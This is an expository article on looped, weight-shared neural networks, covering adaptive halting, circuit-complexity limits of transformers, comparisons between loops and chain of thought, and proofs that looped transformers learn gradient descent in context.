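# Does repeating the same circuit make neural networks reason in explicit, human-like steps?

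## What it means to apply the same circuit repeatedly

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts, rather than on rules that a programmer writes. Most networks pass an input through a stack of layers once to produce an answer. A looped network passes the input through the same layers several times before it answers. The idea comes from older recurrent networks, such as Jeffrey Elman's from 1990. It regained wide attention in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra uses loops. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that OpenAI has not confirmed the report, but he thinks it is likely true.

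People often work things out by repeating one step. To add a column of numbers, for example, someone adds the next number to the running total, keeps the result, and repeats. The design of a network that applies the same circuit repeatedly doesn't require it to learn procedures of this kind, though it seems natural that it would.

### Layers, hidden states and attention

A neural network represents information as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies the entries of a vector by stored weights, adds the products in many combinations, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with the correct ones and slightly adjusts every weight, or parameter, in the direction that reduces the error. The vector passed from one layer to the next is called the hidden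 state and contains the intermediate results of the computation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each position. Each layer, often called a block, has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, it assigns a weight to every position accessible from there and takes the weighted average of their vectors. The second part, a small feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

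Let $h_t$ be the hidden state after $t$ steps. In a conventional stack the update is

$$h_{t+1} = F_t(h_t)$$

The subscript on $F$ means that each layer has its own parameters, so step 5 may do something quite unlike step 4. Such a network is *untied*. In a looped network the update is

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, e)$$

with one function $F$ for every step. This reuse of parameters is *weight tying*, or weight sharing. The extra argument $e$ is the embedded input, meaning the original input after its conversion into vectors. Supplying it afresh at every loop is *input injection*, and without it the hidden state has to hold both the problem and the working. Some looped designs leave it out.

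$F$ may itself contain many layers. In Raschka's example, the small language model Nanbeige4.2-3B passes its hidden state through the same 22 blocks twice, for an effective depth of 44. It stores half as many block parameters as a conventional 44-block model but does just as much arithmetic. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that looping a model N times multiplies its training compute by about N, so comparing it with an unlooped model of the same stored size gives the looped model a computational advantage.

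Any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps can be converted into a single-pass network that computes exactly the same thing. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, do this by copying the shared layers once per step and connecting the copies in sequence. If the copies can have different weights, the result is a larger "super-model" that includes the recurrent network as a special case. At any given depth, looping therefore only restricts what the network can compute. The case for looping must rest on the ability to run more loops after training than during it, or on the kind of solution that training finds under this restriction.

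### One problem, solved by a rule and by a stack

To check whether the string 1011 contains an odd number of 1s, a person would probably go from left to right, keeping a running answer: odd after the first 1, still odd after the 0, even after the next 1, and odd after the last. In symbols, $p_i = p_{i-1} \oplus x_i$, where $x_i$ is the current bit, $p_i$ is the parity so far (1 for odd, 0 for even, starting from 0) and $\oplus$ gives 1 when its two arguments differ. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes this as an internal switch that flips at every 1. A longer string takes more steps, but each step applies the same rule.

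A fixed stack of layers can instead compute parity by counting the ones in a string. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a two-layer network from 1986 that handles strings of one fixed length n. Its first layer has n units, and unit j switches on when the string has at least j ones. The second layer adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. For 1011, units 1, 2 and 3 are on, and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the count is odd. The network never computes a running parity, and the order of the bits doesn't affect the result.

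Their own two-layer transformer computes parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is even or odd, for strings of any length. Its first attention layer averages the bits, which gives k/n, the share of 1s. The feed-forward part marks the position whose index equals k, and the second attention layer tests whether that position is even or odd. With weights set by hand, this transformer classified strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly, though in its basic form the probability it assigns to the correct answer approaches 50% as the strings grow. Transformers trained on examples failed to learn parity, even though two layers can compute it. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, have since proved that two layers is the minimum.

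Counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd or even is an algorithm as general as the switch. A correct answer on a very long string therefore rules out a memorised table but does not show that the network kept a running parity, because it could have counted the 1s instead.

### Repetition over the sequence, over depth and over written text

Researchers use "recurrent" for designs that repeat along different axes. A classic recurrent network repeats over the sequence, taking in one element at a time and updating its state by $s_t = S(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. For parity, it receives one bit per step, so the input is already divided into the steps of a running parity calculation.

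A looped transformer repeats the same layers over depth. It receives all the bits at the start, and each loop updates the vectors at every position at once. The number of loops need not match the number of bits, and the network has to learn an order for processing the bits, if it learns one at all.

A language model that writes out a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning as text before its answer, runs the text so far through its stack of layers, adds one token, and runs the longer text through the same stack again. An ordinary language model with no loops in its architecture thus already applies one fixed circuit hundreds or thousands of times in a long answer. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learns only to check whether the first and last tokens of a string are equal. When the model is applied repeatedly, with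 each prediction appended to the string, it solves parity with no further training. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer can solve parity in a single pass.

These kinds of repetition differ in how much information passes from one step to the next. Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent*, point out that a recurrent network passes on its whole hidden state, while a model that writes text passes on only the tokens. For example, if a program works through the Fibonacci numbers but reports only whether each one exceeds 1,000, its reports don't contain enough information to compute the next number. A chain of thought writes down the number itself, which is why Zhang and colleagues treat it as an approximation to recurrence. Parity is an easy case because the running answer is a single bit, which fits in one token.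 But written reasoning adds to the text that the model must process, whereas loops over depth do not (*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, 2026).

### Learning when to stop

A circuit applied repeatedly needs a stopping point. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) traces the idea of a halting neuron to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2012, but most later work builds on Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (ACT). After each update, an extra output called the halting unit gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after the third update, and ACT cuts the last number to 0.3 so that the weights sum to 1. The final state and output are averages over the three updates with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Training also adds a penalty for each extra update, because without it the network tends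 to continue for as long as it can.

Graves tried this on parity with vectors of 64 elements, all presented at once. Networks without ACT got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a low enough penalty, the mean error fell below 5%, and in the more successful networks the number of updates grew roughly in line with the number of bits. But this compared several steps with one, because the network without ACT never used its recurrent connection and so had only a single hidden layer. The experiment therefore didn't separate the effect of reusing the same circuit from the effect of depth. Graves mentions that each step could have its own parameters, which would have allowed that comparison, but leaves this for future work.

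In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) added the loop to the transformer. Their model repeatedly applies one block of attention and a transition function to all positions at once. At each loop it adds a code for the position and the loop number, so the block can behave somewhat differently on loop 2 and loop 5. This makes the loops slightly less alike than the equation above suggests. The encoder, the half that processes the input, has no input injection either, so the embedded input only sets the starting state. In one version, ACT runs separately at each position, and a position that has halted keeps its state while the others continue.

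ACT proved hard to tune. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) replaced its weighted average with a probability of stopping at each step, and took the answer from the step at which the network stops. The networks were trained on parity problems with 1 to 48 non-zero elements and tested on problems with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect, while ACT stayed at chance. The number of steps rose from about three to five, which is far too few to process one bit per step, so whatever rule the network learned must handle many bits at once. Graves had similarly guessed that his faster networks find the parity of successive chunks and then combine the results.

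Learned stopping is still fragile. In the binary-addition experiments of *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), a PonderNet-style method often ended up stopping at nearly the same step every time. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), later variants of the Universal Transformer have tended to drop ACT.

### Inductive bias and length generalisation

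Suppose a network has learned to give the right parity for every string of up to 20 bits. It may have learned the switch, the count, a huge table, or a function that is right up to 20 bits and always gives "even" beyond that. All of these fit the training data equally well. The *inductive bias* is whatever makes training settle on one of them rather than another, and it can come from the architecture, the training algorithm or how the data are represented. Dehghani and colleagues argue that a fixed stack of distinct layers gives up the "inductive bias towards learning iterative or recursive transformations" that recurrent networks have.

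The obvious test is to give the network problems beyond its training range. *Length generalisation* means answering correctly on inputs longer than any in training. *Depth extrapolation* means answering correctly on problems that need more reasoning steps than any in training. For the running-parity rule, a longer input also needs more steps, but a long story with only one relevant fact needs few.

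Dehghani and colleagues trained models on 40-digit strings and tested them on 400-digit strings. On copying, the Universal Transformer got 91% of characters right, compared with 53% for the standard transformer. It copied 35% of strings without any mistakes, compared with 3% for the standard transformer. On addition, the share of fully correct answers fell to 2% and zero, respectively. The looped model's solution to copying therefore carried over to longer strings better than the standard model's, but it was not an exact copying rule, which would have scored 100%. The loop may not explain the whole improvement, because the Universal Transformers were also trained with randomly shifted position codes to encourage rules that do not depend on absolute position.

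### What "explicit" and "human-like" could mean

The claim that loops produce explicit, human-like reasoning combines several claims that can be true or false independently. "Explicit" can mean that the network works in ordered steps, applying the same rule at each one. It can also mean that someone inspecting the hidden state can decode the intermediate results, such as the running parity after each bit, or that the steps appear in words.

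Chiang and Cholak's transformer shows that these properties can occur separately. After its first attention layer, the share of 1s can be read from one known entry of the hidden state, yet the network reuses no rule. PonderNet reuses a rule, but five steps are too few to count the bits one at a time. A chain of thought is in words by definition, but as Raschka says, nothing guarantees that it faithfully describes what happens inside the model.

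Looping over depth produces no words. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which presents the looped language model Huginn, lists as an advantage that the model can reason without "verbalization at inference time". The lack of written steps affects how a network learns as well as how easily people can follow its reasoning. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) analyse a one-layer transformer that must find the parity of k of its input bits. A single parameter update is enough if training also scores the intermediate parities and supplies the correct ones along the way. Without any supervision of the intermediate steps, training needs a great many updates. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly gives a much better learning guarantee for the parity of the whole string when the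 steps are written out. A looped network trained only on final answers gets no such help, so the success of written steps is weak evidence about unwritten ones.

"Human-like" can refer to errors, to timing or to generalisation. Each reading calls for its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Ordered steps with one reused rule | Accuracy on longer and harder inputs; activation patching, which replaces part of the hidden state with that of another run to see what changes downstream |
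| Decodable intermediate results | Attempts to predict them from the hidden state, including the logit lens, which passes an intermediate state through the model's own output layer |
| Steps in words | Written reasoning, with tests of whether the answer depends on it |
| Human-like errors | The same problems for people and networks, compared item by item |
| Human-like timing | Number of loops set against people's response times |
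| Human-like generalisation | People and networks that learn from similar examples and then face harder ones |

Theory provides only indirect evidence about all of these, by showing what a design can compute or is likely to learn. Attributing any of them to the loop also requires an experiment that uses an untied network of the same effective depth as a control.

Two early papers offer suggestive observations about timing, but neither tested any people. When predicting Wikipedia text character by character, Graves's network used more updates at the spaces between words and more still at commas and full stops, which he compares to the pauses of human readers. It predicted the text about as well without the extra updates. Dehghani and colleagues found that their model used an average of 2.3 steps for questions that depend on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three, with a wide spread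 in each group. They also report that its attention narrows onto the relevant facts over successive steps, which they call very similar to how people would solve the task.

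## What fixed-depth and looped networks can compute in principle

A network can learn a procedure only if some setting of its weights would carry it out. Theorists study which procedures are possible by comparing networks with Boolean circuits, which use gates such as AND, OR and NOT to combine input bits into an answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same depth can all work at once, so depth measures how long a computation takes when hardware is unlimited.

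### TC0 and NC1

TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is. These circuits may use threshold gates, and their size may grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and checks whether at least k, or at most k, of them are 1. Parity is in TC0 because the two-layer counting network from 1986 is essentially such a circuit.

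NC1 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth at most proportional to log n. Going from a thousand input bits to a million only doubles this depth. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because two-input gates can count ones in logarithmic depth. Most complexity theorists expect NC1 to contain problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of bits in each stored value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. For an input of 1,024 tokens, 10 bits can label every position uniquely but are far too few to hold the whole input.

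The feed-forward part of a layer transforms a vector of such values. If the vector has c log₂ n bits in total, it can take only n^c different values, so a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can look up the result in a table. Attention adds up values from n positions, and threshold gates can also do this in constant depth. This is roughly why each layer needs only constant depth, and so does any fixed number of layers.

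Real models store each value in a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32, which restricts precision even more once inputs are long enough. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision far beyond anything practical, so rounding is not the main cause of the limit on what transformers can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal trace that limit to transformers processing all positions in parallel, which is also what makes them efficient to train. Sharing weights doesn't remove the limit by itself, because a looped transformer that always runs 12 loops also has a fixed depth, and the same proof applies.

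### Following five cards

The word problem for S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five items, is to find the combined effect of a list of rearrangements. If the items were five cards in a row, ABCDE, a person would probably move the cards one rearrangement at a time.

Suppose instruction s swaps the first two cards and instruction t swaps the second and third. Doing s and then t turns ABCDE into BACDE and then BCADE. Doing t and then s gives ACBDE and then CABDE. The order changes the result, so counting the instructions isn't enough, whereas parity depends only on how many 1s a string contains.

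Order alone does not make the problem hard. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that constant-depth solutions exist for rearrangements of four items, where order also matters. The group of four-item rearrangements breaks down into a few nested parts, each requiring only counting with remainders. Mathematicians call such groups solvable. S5 is not solvable, and neither is A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce.

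In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the word problems for these two groups are NC1-complete, which means that very simple circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into one of them. His main step was to build an AND gate out of rearrangements. The rearrangement p stands for "x is true", q stands for "y is true", and doing nothing stands for "false". The gate applies p, q, p in reverse and then q in reverse. If x or y is false, the remaining moves cancel and the cards end where they began. If both are true, and p and q are suitable cycles of all five cards, the result is another five-card cycle, which can serve as an input to the next gate. Each level of gates makes the list of instructions four times as long, so log₂ n levels need about n² instructions, a polynomial number. With four cards, nesting these gates a few levels deep always returns the cards to their starting order.

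If a fixed-depth transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal analysed could solve the S5 problem at every length, constant-depth threshold circuits (TC0) could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. So no such transformer exists if TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved that they do.

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that results of this kind concern exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, so a fixed-depth transformer may still handle every list up to some practical length. These results also don't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as a language model does when it writes a chain of thought.

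### Combining items in pairs

A network whose depth grows with the input can overcome the limit, and the depth needn't grow much. Rearrangements are associative, which means that three in a row have the same effect whether the first two or the last two are combined first. The network can therefore work on separate stretches of the list at the same time, as long as it keeps the stretches in order.

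With 16 rearrangements, the first round combines neighbouring pairs and leaves 8, the second leaves 4, the third leaves 2 and the fourth leaves 1. Starting from n items, n/2^r remain after r rounds, so a single item remains when 2^r = n, or r = log₂ n. A list of 1,024 items therefore takes ten rounds, and doubling its length adds only one more. For 1,024 items, both this method and the left-to-right one combine two items 1,023 times, but the left-to-right method has to do so one after another.

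Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a looped transformer can use this kind of shortcut to recognise any regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading from left to right. Parity needs two states, and following the five cards needs 120. The shortcut works because each symbol maps the old state to a new one, and these maps combine in pairs just as rearrangements do. For n tokens, the transformer runs a block of eight layers log₂ n times, rounded up, and then nine more layers once. That is 41 layer applications for 16 tokens and 89 for 1,024, with the same weights for every length.

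Their second result concerns graph connectivity, the problem of whether a path leads from one point of a graph to another. The transformer first records which pairs of points have a direct link. In each loop it checks, for every pair i and j, whether some midpoint k has a known path from i and a known path to j. The longest path it can detect therefore doubles with each loop, from 1 link to 2, 4, 8 and so on. For 1,024 points it needs ten loops of a two-layer block, plus 18 layers that run once. Although this takes few successive steps, the total computation is large, because a graph of n points requires n³ blank tokens as working space, one for every combination of i, k and j. For 1,024 points, that is over a billion tokens.

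These procedures are explicit in that one rule repeats and every intermediate result has a clear meaning, but they are not much like what people do. Someone following the cards keeps track of a single current arrangement, while the pairwise method works out the effects of many separate stretches and combines them. Someone tracing a route on a map doesn't check every pair of towns at once. So a looped network that solved either problem perfectly at every length could be using a method that no person would choose.

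Growing the width instead of the depth is far less efficient. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length, under a mild condition on how its weights depend on that length. Even transformers whose depth grows logarithmically can't solve the hardest problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, unless all polynomial-time problems turn out to be highly parallelisable, which most theorists doubt.

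### A loop as a computer

More loops allow far more general computation. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) built a transformer that executes one instruction of a program per loop. Its input sequence contains the program, a memory and a scratchpad. In each loop, the network fetches the current instruction, copies the required numbers to the scratchpad, does the arithmetic, writes the result back to memory and moves to the next instruction.

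Their simplest machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes three addresses, A, B and C. It subtracts the number in A from the number in B and stores the result in B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction C. Otherwise it continues with the next instruction. For example, if A holds 3 and B holds 10, B becomes 7 and the program continues. If B holds 2 instead, it becomes −1 and the program jumps. Given enough memory and time, programs made only of this instruction can compute anything a computer can.

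The network for SUBLEQ has nine layers, however long the program is, because a longer computation repeats the same layers more times. Giannou and colleagues also showed that a 13-layer network can approximately invert matrices and train a small neural network inside the transformer. *Loom* (2026) fits 22 different instructions into eight layers and adds a compiler for part of the programming language C. One of its programs solves 9×9 Sudoku puzzles with 284 instructions.

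Here each loop is a discrete step that an observer could follow in the memory. But the steps come from a program a person wrote and placed in the input, and Giannou and colleagues chose the weights by hand. They warn that their construction has nothing in common with how developers train real language models. It proves that a looped transformer can execute explicit procedures, but gives no reason to expect that training would produce a transformer that does so.

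### Loops compared with written steps

A chain of thought also lets a transformer compute beyond its fixed depth, because generating each new token runs the layers again. In *To CoT or To Loop?*, Xu and Sato (2025) compare this method with looping by representing a computation as a graph, where each node is an operation and arrows show which earlier results it needs. A model that writes out its reasoning can compute one node at a time, so its number of steps grows with the total number of nodes. A looped transformer can compute every node whose inputs are ready in the same loop, so its number of loops grows with the length of the longest path through the graph.

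For 1,024 rearrangements, the pairwise method takes 1,023 operations, but the longest chain of dependent operations is 10. Ten rounds of looping can therefore replace 1,023 written steps. Moving the cards one instruction at a time also takes 1,023 operations, but each depends on the one before, so looping would save no steps. Loops therefore have an advantage only where the work can run in parallel. The comparison also assumes that the working memory needed at any moment grows no faster than the input, because loops don't add new positions to store results in, as written text does.

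Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, drop this memory condition by letting the network's width grow with the input. They define TC^k like TC0, except that the circuit's depth may grow in proportion to (log n)^k. They prove that (log n)^k loops can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, while the same number of written steps can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). For example, about log n loops can solve every problem in TC1, while about log n written steps can solve only problems in TC0.

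The reason is that a short text carries little information. Ten tokens with two possible symbols each allow only 1,024 different texts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel instead of producing the tokens one at a time. A larger fixed vocabulary allows more texts, but their number is still polynomial in n. The hidden state of a looped network can carry far more information from one step to the next, so this argument doesn't apply to looped networks.

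The gap exists only if TC^(k−1) and TC^k differ, which is also unproved. The theorem also allows a different network for each input length, so it doesn't describe one learned procedure that works at every length. A loop recomputes the whole sequence, while a written step adds one token and reuses stored results, so equal numbers of steps can require different amounts of arithmetic. Xu and Sato defend comparing equal numbers of steps by arguing that a loop and a written step take similar time on parallel hardware.

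They also trained networks on four tasks. On a permutation-type word problem with 64 elements, the looped transformer scored 0.8% with four loops and 100% with six, which is log₂ 64. Chain of thought scored 0.8% with 16 steps and 100% with 32. On arithmetic expressions, the looped transformer scored 99.4% with four loops, while chain of thought scored 82.5% with 64 steps. But on edit distance, the smallest cost of turning one string into another, chain of thought with 64 steps did slightly better than eight loops (94.8% against 90.7%). The results fit the theory's prediction about the number of steps, but they can't show what sharing weights contributes because the comparison didn't include a network without shared weights.

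Loops lose their advantage on yes-or-no problems if the number of steps may grow polynomially instead of logarithmically. Xu and Sato's results imply that looped networks and networks that use a chain of thought can then both decide every problem that has polynomial-size circuits. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that T loops can simulate T steps of a chain of thought if the model chooses each token deterministically.

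Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, which gives written reasoning a separate advantage. Some counting problems have fast randomised methods but no known deterministic methods that are equally good. One example is estimating how many combinations of true and false satisfy a formula like "(A and B) or (C and not D)" but with many more variables. A model that samples its written steps can carry out a randomised method by trying many cases and averaging. The looped transformers in Xu and Sato's analysis can't do this because they compute deterministically until they give an output token. The result relies on the assumption, also unproved, that randomised approximation is more powerful than deterministic approximation for this family of problems. The advantage comes from randomness rather than from words, so the result would not cover a looped network that received random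 numbers along with its input.

### At equal depth, sharing weights only restricts

These theorems compare growing depth with fixed depth, or looping with generating text. None shows any benefit from reusing the same weights at each step, since a network of equal depth with separate weights for each layer can always compute whatever the looped one does.

Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions for regular languages show that reusing the same block can require more layers. In an untied network, each layer can have its round number built in, whereas a shared block must compute from the hidden state which positions are active in the current round. The untied version needs four layers per round plus five more, while the looped version needs eight per round plus nine more. With 33 layers in total, the untied construction handles strings of up to 128 tokens and the looped one up to eight. A better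 looped design might narrow the difference.

In these results, looping helps because it lets a single network change its depth. When the input doubles in length, the looped network runs one more round with the same weights, whereas an untied network would need new layers. A model that always loops the same number of times, such as the two-pass Nanbeige4.2-3B, doesn't have this advantage within a single prediction.

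Untied networks can also learn to use depth roughly as the theory predicts. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers of 6 to 24 layers on the word problem for A5, using 100 million sequences. For each depth, they recorded the greatest length at which the best run was still at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in their untied construction. The fitted line puts the limit at about 23 tokens for 6 layers and a little over 300 for 24. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven tokens. This suggests that the networks learned some parallel method, although accuracy alone can't identify which one. They did so without shared weights, so logarithmic scaling is not evidence of a loop's influence.

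### What training finds

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Parity is the clearest example, since Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that computes it by setting the weights by hand, but the transformers they trained never learned it. Zhang and colleagues say this gap is why they study which solutions training produces rather than which ones an architecture allows.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that circuit classes are also a poor guide to what is hard to learn. The word problems for A5 and S5 are both NC1-complete, so they are equally hard in theory. Looped transformers learned A5 in a way that extended to longer inputs, but got stuck on S5 until the researchers taught them to combine two rearrangements. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to S5's larger multiplication table, which has 120 × 120 entries instead of 60 × 60. The looped networks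 also learned a slower method than the pairwise one that is possible in theory.

When a network fails at a task with several steps, it can be hard to tell whether it has too few layers or training failed to make good use of them. In *Beyond Memorization*, Rodkin, Orel and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers on rows of 20 binary cells, in which a hidden rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its four nearest neighbours. The network saw ten successive rows and had to predict a later one, under rules that had not appeared in training. Accuracy was 95% for the next row, 40% for the row after that, and below 25% for three or four rows ahead. Rodkin and colleagues estimate, but have not proved, that four layers could in principle apply the rule two or three times. Accuracy on the later rows rose sharply when they added layers, so part of the problem may have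 been a lack of depth. But when they trained four-layer networks to write out the intermediate rows as a chain of thought, accuracy was almost perfect up to four rows ahead. Four layers are evidently enough to learn to infer the rule and apply it repeatedly when each application gets its own passes through the network.

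## Why shared weights might favour a repeated rule

An untied network can apply the same rule at every layer, but training has to produce a separate copy of the rule in each one. A looped network needs only one copy. This may push looped networks towards repeated procedures for two main reasons. Such procedures take less information to describe, and every loop helps to train the same weights.

### One rule and a step count

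The description length of a solution is the number of bits needed to write it down. A standard transformer block of width D has about 12D² parameters, because attention uses four D × D matrices and the feed-forward part usually has two matrices of size D × 4D. At width 512, a looped solution that repeats one block 24 times has 12 × 512² ≈ 3.1 million parameters, while an untied solution with 24 distinct blocks has about 75 million. At 16 bits per parameter, the looped solution takes about 50 million bits and the untied one about 1.2 billion. The looped solution must also specify the number of steps, which adds only five bits for 24 steps.

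This comparison assumes that the 24 untied blocks have nothing in common. If they were identical, anyone could describe them just as briefly by writing out one block and adding "repeat 24 times". But nothing in ordinary training pushes separate blocks to become identical, while sharing weights guarantees it.

A preference for short programs does not account for how long they run. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts both, |p| + log₂ t, where |p| is the program's length in bits and t is its running time. Doubling the running time adds one bit, so looping 24 times instead of once adds less than five bits.

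Even this mild time penalty can change which solution is preferred. For 1,024 card rearrangements, the pairwise method needs ten rounds instead of 1,023 successive steps, which lowers its penalty by about 6.7 bits if t counts successive steps. Suppose its program is five bits longer because it has to keep track of which stretches to combine. Working through the rearrangements one at a time, as a person would, then takes the shorter program, but the pairwise method scores better on Levin's measure. Graves's ACT also penalises extra steps, whereas ordinary training with a fixed number of loops does not, since every rule runs for the same time.

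### Every loop trains the same rule

Let θ be the shared parameters, T the number of loops and ℓ the error of the final answer. Training adjusts θ using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would change the error. Because θ acts at every loop, its gradient is a sum:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial F(h_t, e; \theta)}{\partial \theta}$$

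The first factor in each term is the effect of the state that the loop produces on the final error, through all the later loops. The second is the direct effect of θ on that state. In an untied network, the gradient for each layer contains only that layer's term.

Suppose each step of a very small network multiplies a number by a weight, the input is 1, and the target after three steps is 8. An untied network, which has a separate weight for each step, can use 2, 2 and 2, but also 1, 1 and 8, or any other three numbers whose product is 8. A looped network reuses one weight, a, so a³ must equal 8, and the only real solution is to double the number at each step. The looped network can also run a fourth step, which gives 16, while the untied network has no fourth layer.

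The answer 16 is correct if the task was to double the number once per step, but if 8 was the final answer, the extra loop has replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Sharing weights therefore guarantees that the network has a rule to apply at steps beyond the training range, but not that the rule is useful there.

Adding up the terms can also make training harder, because they partly cancel if loop 2 needs a larger weight and loop 20 a smaller one. Gao and colleagues raise a related concern about running a 48-layer stack twice. The third layer then acts at depths 3 and 51, where the hidden states may need quite different processing. Their model instead applies each layer twice in a row. They acknowledge having no direct evidence of conflicting gradients.

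### Learning to do gradient descent

The clearest theorems on what looped transformers learn concern linear regression. Each prompt contains n examples, each pairing an input vector x with a number y = w·x, followed by a new x for which the network must predict y. The hidden vector w changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to work it out from the examples without changing its parameters.

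Gradient descent solves this by starting from a guess for w and repeatedly correcting it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n} A \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w_t \cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

The matrix A, called the preconditioner, sets the size of the correction in each direction. With one-dimensional inputs, A is a single number a, and each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − as, where s is the average of x² in the prompt. With w = 10, a = 1 and s = 0.8, the guesses for w are 0, 8, 9.6 and 9.92.

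Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, proved that a simplified looped transformer with the lowest possible training error takes one gradient descent step per loop. Its preconditioner is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. In the one-dimensional example, a ≈ 1/s, so one step removes almost all the error. Some error remains because s varies between prompts while a stays fixed, and further loops correct it.

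They also proved that training approaches this solution when the inputs vary equally in all directions. This was not obvious, because networks often train more easily with many spare parameters, and sharing weights removes most of them. Their proof shows that the gradient can't become tiny while the error is still large, so training doesn't get stuck at a bad solution.

However, the theorem covers a model that has only attention, without the usual softmax function or a feed-forward part, and the researchers fix most of its weights so that training can adjust only A and one extra vector. This nearly builds in gradient descent, so training mainly finds the right preconditioner. The guarantee also requires about 655 million examples per prompt for ten-dimensional inputs and two loops, and each further loop multiplies that number by more than 16. In the researchers' experiments, training converged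 with far fewer examples, sometimes fewer than the number of dimensions. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that a linear looped transformer can carry out many gradient steps without such huge prompts if the examples cover all directions fairly evenly.

Another weakness is that Gatmiry and colleagues' error bound is worse than the error a single gradient step achieves, as *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out. That paper proves a better bound, under which two or more loops beat a single layer. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights, because looping also adds depth. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks of the same depth without shared weights, the error was roughly the same as for the looped networks.

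In a more striking experiment, networks trained with only two or five loops kept improving when they ran for more loops, including on inputs with a different covariance. A network that had learned a correct rule for gradient descent would behave this way.

### Where the untied solution breaks

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, compared looped and untied networks on prompts whose covariance varies widely. They proved that, for certain training distributions, an untied network can have zero training error and still fail badly after a tiny change in the distribution. The change needed to cause this failure shrinks roughly as 9^(−L) for L layers. For ten layers, that factor is less than one in three billion.

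The one-dimensional case shows how this can happen. Suppose s is either 1 or 9 in training. A two-layer untied network can fit each value separately, using a step size of 1 in the first layer and 1/9 in the second. The remaining error is (1 − s)(1 − s/9), which is zero for both training values. At s = 5, the error is about −1.78, which is larger in magnitude than the error of 1 that the network would leave if it made no correction.

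A looped network has to use the same step size twice, so it can't remove both errors completely. With a step size of 1/5, two loops leave 64% of the error at s = 1 and s = 9, which is much worse than the untied network. But the error now shrinks with each loop for every value of s between 1 and 9, and at most about 1% remains after 20 loops.

Gatmiry and colleagues proved that the best looped network generalises to most other distributions over the same range, provided that training includes enough prompts with large covariance. Without such prompts, the network could learn a step size that is too big for them. The proof is the most direct theoretical support for the claim that sharing weights favours a general rule, since an untied network can reach zero training error with a fragile solution that the looped one can't represent. But it covers only the best possible solutions under particular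 conditions, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training of an untied network would find that fragile solution.

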